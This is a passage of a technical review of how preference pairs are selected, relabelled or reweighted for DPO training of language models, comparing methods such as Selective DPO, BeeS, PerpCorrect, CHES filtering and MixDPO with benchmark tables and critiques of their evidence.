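Gao and colleagues consider two of the three hardest pairs mislabelled. In one, the prompt describes how to get World Cup tickets and asks whether a further sentence follows from the text, with the options yes, no, or impossible to say. The rejected response is "Yes", while the chosen response talks enthusiastically about passports and doesn't pick an option.

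That chosen response is written in much the same style that the model learns to reject from the easiest pairs. Held-out loss is high when a pair's label contradicts what a model has learned from the other pairs. This can happen because the pair requires a skill the model lacks, because the label is wrong, or because the dataset's labels favour a style in some pairs and disfavour it in others. The loss alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

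### Selective DPO step by step

The method starts from a model that follows instructions but has had no preference training.

1. Compute each pair's average held-out loss, using six copies of the model trained on random halves of the data.
2. Sort the pairs by this loss and keep the easiest part, which for UltraFeedback is 50%.
3. Return to the starting model and train it with DPO on the kept pairs, once through, from the easiest to the hardest.

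Selective DPO uses the six copies only to rank the pairs. Using more copies improved the length-controlled win rate, and Gao and colleagues chose six to balance this gain against the extra compute. In total, Selective DPO takes three and a half training passes over the data, compared with one for ordinary DPO.

### Results on UltraFeedback

The table compares Selective DPO with ordinary DPO and with SimPO and WPO, two variants that change the loss. WPO gives some pairs more weight than others. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard figures are win rates in percent, and the MT-Bench figures are grades from GPT-4.

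| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None on preferences | 8.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| | SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 7.3 |
| | WPO | 24.4 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 7.4 |
| | Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | None on preferences | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
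| | DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 7.7 |
| | SimPO | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 | 7.7 |
| | WPO | 23.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 | 7.7 |
| | Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 | 8.0 |

Removing the hardest pairs raises the length-controlled win rate over ordinary DPO by 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. These gains are large for a method that only discards data. The headline gain of 9 to 16 points reported by Gao and colleagues matches the raw win rate, which does not adjust for longer answers. Arena-Hard scores rise by 6.6 points for Mistral and 8.2 for Llama. MT-Bench scores barely change, but this means little because the benchmark separates models so poorly.

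Selective DPO's lead over the other variants is much smaller. It beats WPO by 2.7 and 1.8 points on the length-controlled win rate and by a point or less on Arena-Hard. With Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, it beats SimPO and WPO on raw win rate but only about matches them after controlling for length. Removing the hard pairs seems to make plain DPO about as good as the best modified losses.

Gao and colleagues also found that a model trained this way assigns higher likelihoods to its own answers, which they take as a sign of fewer hallucinations. But a model can assign a high likelihood to a false answer, and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Selective DPO scored below ordinary DPO on three of the four models.

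### Does the gain come from removing hard pairs?

Part of the gap between DPO and Selective DPO in the table could come from the training recipe. Gao and colleagues took the DPO scores from the paper that introduced SimPO, but trained Selective DPO themselves and tried five learning rates for it.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem because they ran the DPO baseline too. They trained Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7k in three ways: with all the pairs in random order, with all the pairs from easy to hard, and with only the easiest 50% (60% for Argilla-7k) in random order. They tuned the learning rate for the random-order runs and reused it for the others, which if anything favours ordinary DPO. They ran each setting with three seeds and scored the answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts with ArmoRM instead of GPT-4.

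Every model did better when trained on only the easy pairs, on both datasets. When training moved from easy pairs to hard ones, performance dropped at the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues report that the hard pairs lowered win rate by 9.4% across the four models on UltraFeedback, and by less on Argilla-7k. The easy pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted, so nearly all the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, though the final method still sorts.

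The main results don't include a model trained on a random half of the data, a control that Diwan and colleagues' experiment also lacked. Zhang and colleagues did train five models with DPO on random subsets of UltraFeedback, containing between 52% and 64% of the pairs. The win rates on AlpacaEval prompts stayed within about 3 points of those from the full dataset, sometimes above and sometimes below. These win rates are against each model's own starting point, not GPT-4 Turbo, so the scales differ. Still, a smaller dataset alone is unlikely to have raised Mistral's score by 12 points.

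The choice of 50% is more of a concern because Gao and colleagues based it on the curves from the three-way experiment, which used the same 805 prompts as the final AlpacaEval 2 test. They suggest that others also tune the share on AlpacaEval 2. Choosing the share on the test prompts gives Selective DPO an advantage on that benchmark, though a different judge produced the final scores. The Arena-Hard gains are better evidence because that benchmark uses different prompts.

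Keeping more than half of the pairs brought back harmful ones, but keeping far too few left only the simplest. That also hurt performance, and it may explain Qi and colleagues' poor results with a tenth of the pairs.

### Longer answers and an outside rerun

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer answers, and their results show it. Both models' raw win rates were lower than their length-controlled win rates after ordinary DPO, but higher after Selective DPO.

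In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang and colleagues reran the method using the held-out losses that Gao and colleagues released, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the length-controlled rate first and the raw rate second.

| Starting model | Preference data | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | 9.4 / 16.8 | 8.9 / 30.4 |
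| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 5.1 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | UltraFeedback | 2.4 / 3.6 | 3.1 / 5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Argilla-7k | 2.9 / 12.2 | 3.6 / 5.2 |

For Llama on UltraFeedback, the raw win rate nearly doubled while the length-controlled win rate fell slightly, as one would expect if the judge mostly rewarded longer answers. None of the length-controlled changes in the table is much larger than chance variation. The Arena-Hard gains also disappeared, with Llama going from 20.4% to 20.5% and Mistral from 10.0% to 10.2%.

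The rerun also has weaknesses. Pang and colleagues were testing Selective DPO as a competitor to their own method, and they report Mistral's raw win rate as 5.5% in one table and 3.7% in another. When they applied Selective DPO to a Llama 3 model that Meta had already tuned for chat, the raw win rate was 1.1%, compared with 20.3% for DPO, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair result. But the ranking of the UltraFeedback pairs was the same as in the original work, so differences in training or judging must explain the missing gains. The length-controlled improvement is evidently less robust than it appeared in the original results.

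### The cost in mathematics

Mistral did worse at maths when the hard pairs were removed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues give two reasons. The hard pairs often involve calculation, so removing them also removed much of the mathematics from the training data. The trained model also often reached the right answer but gave it in a conversational reply, while the benchmark requires a fixed format.

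Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. It also raised Mistral's average over six such benchmarks from 58.4% to 62.1%, compared with 60.5% for ordinary DPO. A developer who chose the share of pairs to keep using only chat prompts would have missed this improvement.

The other three models also scored below ordinary DPO on GSM8K, but by smaller margins of 0.8 points for Gemma, 2.4 for Qwen and 6.1 for Llama. In Pang and colleagues' rerun, Mistral scored 28.5% after Selective DPO and 30.5% after ordinary DPO. Mistral's drop to 14.5% may therefore be peculiar to one training run, although Selective DPO scored lower than ordinary DPO in both.

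### Why do the hard pairs do damage?

Gao and colleagues tested three explanations on Mistral 7B with Argilla-7k.

Mislabelling seems to explain little of the harm done by hard pairs. When the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs were reversed and the models were trained again from easy to hard, performance still dropped. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, reversing only the labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama, far less than removing the hard pairs did. Label smoothing, which here treats every label as correct with a probability of 0.6, gave 15.2% for Mistral and 17.7% for Llama.

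The 40% test counts only against the idea that most of the labels on the hardest pairs are wrong. If 30% of the labels in that group were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong, so training should go badly both before and after the change. Argilla-7k is also the cleaner of the two datasets. Hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain labelling errors, so part of the benefit of removing them there may well come from removing mistakes.

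Another possibility is that hard pairs are a different kind of text, and that a model trained on them last forgets what it learned from the easy ones. To test this, Gao and colleagues filled part of every batch with randomly drawn pairs and the rest with pairs in sorted order, so that the model trained on both kinds throughout. This didn't help, and changing the learning rate neither reduced nor delayed the drop.

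After setting aside these explanations, Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. This is partly an argument by elimination, so it is weaker if they overlooked an alternative. A mixture of wrong labels, contradictions of style, and tasks that are too difficult would also pass all three tests.

### Can larger models use harder pairs?

If capacity is the limit, a larger model should benefit from more of the dataset. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla-7k, ten times each, with the pairs sorted from easy to hard. For each size, they fitted a parabola to the ArmoRM win rates and took its peak as the best share of data to use.

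| Model size (parameters) | Best share of Argilla-7k |
|---|---|
| 3 billion | 64% |
| 7 billion | 71% |
| 14 billion | 81% |

The shares rise as predicted, and ten runs per size make luck a less likely explanation. The examples near the 60% mark also fit the idea, because a larger model is more likely to be able to add long numbers or translate into Filipino. But the location of a peak depends on the choice of fitted curve, and the difference between 64% and 81% is only about 1,200 pairs. Bad labels may also do less damage to larger models, which would move the peak the same way even if no pair were beyond a model's capacity.

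Pairs that were easy for a small Qwen model were usually easy for a larger one, and pairs that were hard for a large model were usually hard for a smaller one. This agrees with the stable learning order and suggests that model size mostly moves the cut-off. But when Gao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model using the 3-billion-parameter model's ranking, it gained less than it did from its own.

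That is inconvenient, because ranking with a small model would be the natural way to reduce the compute needed for the six extra training runs. Pang and colleagues report that a full run on UltraFeedback takes about 40 minutes on eight H100 chips, and that computing the held-out losses takes another 20. Those 20 minutes can't include training the six models, which would take two hours at that speed.

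The capacity claim rests on three sizes of one model family and a dataset of 7,000 pairs. If the trend continued, a model several times larger than 14 billion parameters would do best on the whole dataset, so removing pairs with Selective DPO would not help.

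## Are the hardest pairs mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues concluded that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity, and they found little evidence in their label-flipping test that wrong labels were to blame. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, treat label errors as the main problem and train only on pairs that rank as easy by both an implicit and an external margin.

### Why a negative margin doesn't prove a wrong label

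A low or negative margin, like the held-out loss, can't show whether the label is wrong, the two responses are about equally good, or the model is mistaken. The margin depends only on the two texts, the label and the models' probabilities.

*RE-PO* (2025) gives an example of what looks like a wrong label. The prompt asks for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The chosen response starts with the right number, 13, but then adds a long series of further problems and solutions, some of them wrong. A Mistral model trained with the paper's method assigned the label a confidence of about 0.037. The text of the response supports that low score, but a model could also mistakenly give a correct label a score this low.

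How often a negative margin means a wrong label depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled, and the model ranks the better response higher 70% of the time. The margin is then negative for 140 of the mislabelled pairs, but also for 240 of the 800 correctly labelled ones, so only 37% of the pairs with negative margins are mislabelled. If the model were right 90% of the time, the share would be 69%.

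Nobody knows what share of the labels in the public datasets is wrong. For HH-RLHF, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model's preferences differed from 25% of that dataset's labels.

The example also assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly. In practice, labellers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, where a model is probably less reliable too. Cho and colleagues tested how uneven errors affect their method, PLC-DPO, which gives each pair a flip weight that rises as its margin falls. They reversed some labels on purpose and measured how often a reversed pair had a higher flip weight than an untouched one, where guessing would give 50%. With 20% of labels reversed at random, the figure was 73%. When they reversed labels on hard pairs instead, it was 49%, and with only 5% reversed this way, it fell to 29%.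 This is probably because the model had already misranked many of the hard pairs, so reversing their labels made them match its mistakes and look easy.

The margin also does not reliably distinguish ties from errors. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, and randomly labelled one response in each as chosen. The weight meant to detect ties flagged these pairs 62% of the time, but the flip weight flagged them 66%.

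### How noise shrinks a model's parameters

Deng and colleagues' theory supposes that the true reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that training has to recover the weights. Whoever labels a pair sees its true reward margin $m^*$ plus a random error $\zeta$. If all pairs were of one type, the margin $\hat m$ that training arrives at would satisfy

$$\sigma(\hat m) = \mathbb{E}_\zeta\big[\sigma(m^* + \zeta)\big]$$

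If the true margin is 2, a labeller who makes no errors has an 88% chance of picking the better response. Suppose instead that the labeller misjudges the margin by +2 or −2 with equal probability. Half the time the labeller sees a margin of 4 and has a 98% chance of picking the better response, and half the time the labeller sees a margin of 0 and chooses at random. The average is 74%, which corresponds to a margin of 1.05. The errors average zero but cut the learned margin almost in half, because an upward error can add little to a probability that is already high. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage.

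Keeping only the pairs with large observed margins has the opposite effect. If we keep only the pairs with an error of +2, training produces a margin of 4, twice the true value. To recover the true margin of 2, about 79% of the pairs would need an upward error. The theory therefore gives a reason to favour large margins but doesn't determine how strongly to favour them. Deng and colleagues add that when every remaining pair points the same way, larger weights always reduce the loss, so training needs regularisation or early stopping.

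The same model predicts that wrong labels are more common among pairs with small true margins. With errors of ±2, the labeller picks the worse response 45% of the time at a true margin of 0.5, but 6% at a margin of 4.

The argument assumes fixed features and errors that average to zero and are small compared with the true margin. It also assumes that we can select pairs by the margin the labeller saw, but Deng and colleagues have to estimate margins with other models, whose errors differ from the labeller's.

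A more basic objection is that shrinkage by itself doesn't make a model prefer worse responses. Halving every reward leaves the responses in the same order and, by the formula for DPO's ideal policy, has the same effect as doubling beta. A developer could undo it by halving beta, without discarding any data. Noise does lasting harm when it distorts some features more than others, for example when tired labellers favour whichever answer is longer. The shrinkage argument doesn't cover that case, though selecting clear pairs might help with it too.

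### Combining two margins

Deng and colleagues' method, BeeS, estimates each pair's margin from two sources:

1. Train a small model with DPO on 2,000 pairs drawn at random. They use a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters.
2. Compute every pair's implicit margin with this model, leaving out beta, and its external margin with a public reward model of 8 billion parameters from Skywork.
3. Turn each margin into a probability that the label is right, and combine the two.
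4. Train the target model on the pairs with the highest combined probability.

The third step uses a straight line between a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$, followed by Bayes' rule for two independent sources:

$$p_i = \frac{\min(\max(m_i, L), U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

They set $L$ to −2 and use the data to choose a $U$ near the top of the range, where few pairs remain. The next table shows two invented pairs, with $U$ set to 6 for both margins.

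| Pair | Implicit margin | Probability | External margin | Probability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources agree | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.625 | 0.83 |
| Sources disagree | 4 | 0.75 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.30 |

When both sources favour the label, the combined probability is higher than either alone. But the same implicit margin of 4 isn't enough to keep the pair if the external margin is negative.

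These numbers work as a ranking score but aren't real probabilities. A margin of zero maps to 0.25 here, so ties count as probable errors. A margin of −2 or below maps to 0, which normally rules the pair out regardless of the other source's margin, but if that margin is at or above $U$, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

### Do the two margins agree?

Deng and colleagues found that implicit and external margins were only weakly related across four datasets. Many UltraFeedback pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative external ones, and vice versa. But implicit margins from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters agreed closely. The paper shows both results as scatter plots, without correlation coefficients.

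Cho and colleagues found a stronger link on UltraFeedback between their flip weight and the scores of a newer Skywork reward model. The reward model contradicted 22.9% of the labels in 8,000 held-out pairs. A contradicted pair had a higher flip weight than an uncontradicted one 78% of the time, and the flip weight had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the strength of the disagreement. Their policy had far more preference training than Deng and colleagues' small model, which may explain the difference.

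The 1B and 3B models agree, so a small model can be used in place of a larger related one. But their agreement is weak evidence that either is right about a label, since related models probably make many of the same mistakes. Agreement between an implicit and an external margin is stronger evidence because the two fail in different ways.

### What happened when they trained on each kind of pair

Deng and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on sets of 2,000 pairs, selected in different ways from Reddit summaries, HH-RLHF dialogues and UltraFeedback. They removed outliers before selecting the pairs with the most positive and most negative margins. The table shows win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

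| Pairs used | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| External margin: largest | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margin: near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| External margin: most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin: largest | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin: near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin: most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
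| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, usually by less than 10 points. Pairs with the most negative margins did far worse in most comparisons. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell from 83% with random pairs to 26% or 37%.

Limited model capacity is unlikely to explain this, because the training loss fell as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, while on near-zero pairs it levelled off at a higher value. The model could therefore learn the negative pairs, and learning them made its answers worse. Wrong labels would have this effect, but so would correct labels that share a preference for answers the judge scores poorly, such as very short ones. The 2,000 pairs are only about 3% of UltraFeedback, so the result applies to the extreme end of the range and not to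 every pair with a negative margin.

Selecting pairs with large margins from a single source didn't always work well either. On Reddit summaries, the pairs with the largest implicit margins did worse than random pairs, and on HH-RLHF, those with the largest external margins did slightly worse than random. BeeS did well on all three datasets.

In the larger experiments, Deng and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B on 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the dataset. One was a base version that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the other was Meta's chat version. They also used a variant of the dataset called Llama-UltraFeedback, in which the chat model wrote the responses. The figures are AlpacaEval 2 win rates, length-controlled / raw.

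| Pairs used | Base, UltraFeedback | Chat, UltraFeedback | Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | Chat, Llama-UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 / 6.7 | 22.9 / 22.6 | 9.6 / 6.7 | 22.9 / 22.6 |
| Random | 12.3 / 11.0 | 22.7 / 24.6 | 11.6 / 9.5 | 31.5 / 31.9 |
| Low perplexity gap | 13.9 / 11.4 | 28.2 / 28.0 | 11.1 / 7.9 | 35.0 / 34.3 |
| Largest external margins | 16.6 / 14.8 | 26.3 / 25.2 | 21.1 / 18.6 | 35.1 / 34.8 |
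| Largest implicit margins | 19.3 / 17.8 | 29.7 / 29.4 | 18.9 / 16.3 | 33.7 / 32.9 |
| BeeS | 19.5 / 19.1 | 30.0 / 30.5 | 21.7 / 20.0 | 36.4 / 36.5 |
| All pairs | 17.3 / 15.3 | 28.6 / 26.5 | 19.9 / 16.5 | 32.3 / 32.4 |

BeeS beats random selection by 5 to 10 points on the length-controlled win rate, so using less data doesn't fully explain the gain. Its lead over the full dataset is smaller, at 1.4 to 4.1 points length-controlled and about 4 points raw. With three other chat models, the length-controlled lead was 8.0 points for Mistral 7B, 6.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and only 0.2 for Qwen2.5 14B. Deng and colleagues ran each setting once, and their headline gain of 3 to 8 points fits these results only if one takes the larger of the two win-rate increases for each model.

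On UltraFeedback, selecting pairs by the implicit margin alone did almost as well as BeeS, so most of the benefit there needed no reward model. However, the pairs in the row for low perplexity gaps, whose responses scored almost the same on a measure based on perplexity, beat random pairs in three of the four length-controlled comparisons. Pairs that are close by one likelihood score can evidently still be useful.

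BeeS also helped when the model generated new pairs as it improved. In each of three rounds, the policy answered 20,000 prompts and a reward model picked the best and worst responses. Training on only 5,000 of these pairs per round raised the chat model's final length-controlled win rate from 44.5% to 48.5% and its raw win rate from 53.1% to 55.0%, with slightly shorter answers. Pairs chosen for a large margin under one reward model can still be near-ties under another.

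The warning about inflated parameters held in practice. When Deng and colleagues lowered beta to 0.01 and trained for two epochs on the pairs with the largest margins, the chat models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. A lower learning rate or a single epoch prevented this.

### Detecting wrong labels by perplexity

Kong and colleagues had tried to correct labels a year earlier with PerpCorrect, their perplexity-difference method. After training the stand-in model, they fitted two bell curves to the scores, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones, centred at equal distances on either side of zero. They then reversed every label whose score fell on the wrong-label side of the point where the curves cross.

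In a test with artificial errors, 40% of the labels in a dataset called Golden HH were reversed at random. A Llama 2 7B model trained on this data with ordinary DPO ranked 53% of test pairs correctly, barely above chance. With PerpCorrect, it ranked 95% correctly. On a more complex set of conversations, a smaller model improved from 52% to 68%.

Random reversals are close to the ideal case for this method. Reversing a label flips the sign of the perplexity difference, so the two curves mirror each other. Golden HH also replaces the original chosen responses with better ones, so the correct choice should be fairly obvious in most pairs. Real errors probably occur more often where the responses are similar in quality, and the curves would overlap there. The experiments also measured only how well models rank pairs, not how well they write.

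### Remove or reverse?

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four public datasets with their original labels. PerpCorrect wasn't included, but the method closest to it compares how much the prompt lowers each response's perplexity, then removes or reverses the pairs with the smallest difference. Compared with no cleaning, reversing these labels lowered a Llama 3 8B model's average reward on all four datasets, while removing the pairs raised it on two. This is a loose test of PerpCorrect's idea, because the scoring model had no preference training and a small difference may indicate a tie rather than a wrong label.

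Five of the methods had one version that removed pairs and another that reversed them. Removing gave the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons between the two. The best method overall removed a pair when most of a group of six reward models disagreed with its label, and it beat uncleaned data on every dataset.

Yeh and Li then read 50 of the pairs this method had flagged in one dataset. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Some had correct labels. Reversing a label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and it makes a correct label wrong.

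Reversal has worked elsewhere. *RLTHF* reversed the labels that a model contradicted, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a set of Reddit summaries. DPO produced larger gains with the new labels on both datasets. Cho and colleagues' method reverses labels only in proportion to the flip weight. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on UltraFeedback with its original labels. Across four test sets, its win rate against ordinary DPO averaged 59.0% with the full method and 51.6% without reversal. They chose the test sets on which their method's parts showed the clearest effect, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

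## Is the fault in the hard pairs or in the way they are trained on?

Even a correctly labelled pair can make a model worse, because DPO often makes the chosen response less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Removing or reversing labels treats the pairs as the problem, but if likelihood displacement explains the harm that hard pairs do, training on them differently might make them useful.

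### How both likelihoods can fall

The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-likelihoods, not on how high they are. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-likelihood of −100 and the rejected one −102, and after training the policy gives them −110 and −142. The gap has grown from 2 to 32, so with a beta of 0.1 the implicit margin is 3 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.05. Pair A in the earlier table has the same loss, but its chosen response became more probable. In this example the chosen response became about 22,000 times less probable, and the probability it lost went to responses outside the pair.

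The DPO gradient shows when this happens. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. A training step moves the parameters a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g_c - g_r$, which changes the log-likelihoods by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c \mid x) \approx \epsilon \big(\lVert g_c \rVert^2 - \langle g_c, g_r \rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_r \mid x) \approx \epsilon \big(\langle g_c, g_r \rangle - \lVert g_r \rVert^2\big)$$

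The inner product $\langle g_c, g_r \rangle$ is large when the same parameter changes make both responses more probable, as we would expect for similar responses. If it exceeds $\lVert g_c \rVert^2$, the chosen response becomes less probable. For example, if $\lVert g_c \rVert^2 = 1$, $\lVert g_r \rVert^2 = 4$ and the inner product is 1.5, the chosen response's log-likelihood falls by $0.5\epsilon$ and the rejected one's by $2.5\epsilon$. The gap between them still grows, as it always does to this approximation. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement and derives such conditions for several margin-based losses.

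Both log-likelihoods can fall only if $g_r$ is longer than $g_c$. Improbable responses tend to have longer gradients, so this may become more likely as training lowers the rejected response's probability. That would fit the training curves in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), where the chosen response's log-likelihood rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected one's falls throughout.

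### From "No" to "Yes"

A small example shows where the lost probability can go. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its hidden embedding, a vector computed from the text so far, and the token's output vector. Suppose each output vector is a single number measuring how negative the word is, with 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding by the difference between their vectors, 2 − 3 = −1. The scores of the three words then change by −2, −3 and +2. If their probabilities were 85%, 5% and 10%, they become 13%, 0.3% and 86%. The loss has improved slightly because "No" is further ahead of "Never", but the model's most likely answer is now "Yes".

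Razin and colleagues saw the same thing in real models. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned three models to give the chosen one-word answer, and ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the probability of the chosen word before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
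|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |

The last row has the largest fall, but it is harmless because the probability moved to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. The damage depends on where the probability goes, and it moved to words with opposite meanings when the chosen and rejected words were close in meaning. One prompt and one token were enough to cause displacement, so it can happen without limited model capacity or conflicting labels.

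### A similarity score from hidden embeddings

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Add up the model's hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response to get $H_c$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $H_r$. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, but uses sums of hidden embeddings instead. A high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it substitutes 1 for a set of coefficients that were mostly positive in practice.

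To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and a second dataset, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each subset. On UltraFeedback, the higher a subset's CHES score, the more displacement occurred, for all three models. The chosen responses became more probable in the lowest-scoring subsets and much less probable in the highest-scoring ones. Two other similarity measures, the number of edits separating the texts and the match between their final hidden embeddings, were not useful predictors of displacement.

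However, CHES partly measures length. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms and raises the score. Razin and colleagues therefore average over tokens instead of summing when they use the score for filtering.

A likelihood gap compares how probable two responses are, whereas CHES compares how the model represents them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reproduces two UltraFeedback pairs that illustrate why this difference matters. In one, the responses differ only in whether they say "into the brainstorming session" or "to the brainstorming session". In the other, the user asks how the assistant has been, and one response explains that an AI has no feelings while the other says "I'm doing well, thank you for asking! How about you?" A model could easily give both pairs a gap near zero,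 although it can learn almost nothing from the first and the second shows two quite different ways to answer. CHES addresses the part of the DPO gradient that the margin leaves out, but it can't show whether a label is right either.

### Training towards refusal

The most serious case in the paper concerns safety. Razin and colleagues tried to make the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

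For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", DPO lowered the probability of both refusals when it was trained to lower only one, which left more probability for compliance. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so better labels wouldn't have helped much.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and DPO now raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response, also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Training on so few pairs could explain why the rates didn't fall, but hardly why they rose.

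Most pairs with high scores had two refusals or two compliant answers, so one could probably have done the same filtering in this experiment with the judge's labels. CHES would be more useful where no one has sorted the responses into types.

### Does displacement explain the harm on ordinary chat data?

Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many chat models and that displacement may often be benign in those cases, and they don't claim that it usually does damage.

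Pang and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback support this caution. They trained Llama 3 8B on the 90% and the 50% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 8.1% and 6.2%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all pairs. Three modified losses that keep the likelihood of the chosen response from falling scored between 4.3% and 4.6%. If displacement were the main problem with DPO on this dataset, at least one of these remedies should have helped. However, Pang and colleagues were comparing the remedies with their own method and may not have found the best settings for them.

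Later work has mostly looked for better losses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how distance from the reference model is measured. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) bears more directly on hard pairs. For pairs with a weak preference signal, it replaces the DPO gradient with a search for small parameter changes that raise the likelihood of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. But a new loss may not be enough. *ECHO* (2026) traces a collapse in the model's vocabulary to an offset that preference training builds up across its final hidden states, and adding a supervised term on the chosen response didn't prevent it. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple tests.

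### MixDPO: supervised training on the hardest pairs

Pang and colleagues propose a simpler change, keeping the hard pairs but not running DPO on them. They measure difficulty by UltraFeedback's ratings rather than by a likelihood, so their hard pairs are those whose two responses received nearly equal ratings from the judge.

In their experiment with three difficulty levels, the hardest pairs gave the worst win rates. During training on those pairs, the loss also fell more slowly, the model ranked fewer pairs correctly, and the implicit margins stayed small. Deng and colleagues saw a similar stall on pairs with margins near zero.

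Pang and colleagues attribute the poor results to likelihood displacement between similar responses. These curves can't confirm that because they track the loss, the accuracy and the margin, which don't show whether the chosen response became less probable. The small margins look more like a sign that the model is learning little. Pairs with small rating differences also tended to have less similar responses, according to a text-embedding model. Pang and colleagues suspect a weakness in the embedding model, but it may also be that GPT-4 often gives equal ratings to quite different answers.

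MixDPO has two stages:

1. Sort the pairs from the largest rating difference to the smallest, and run DPO on those with a difference of at least 0.5.
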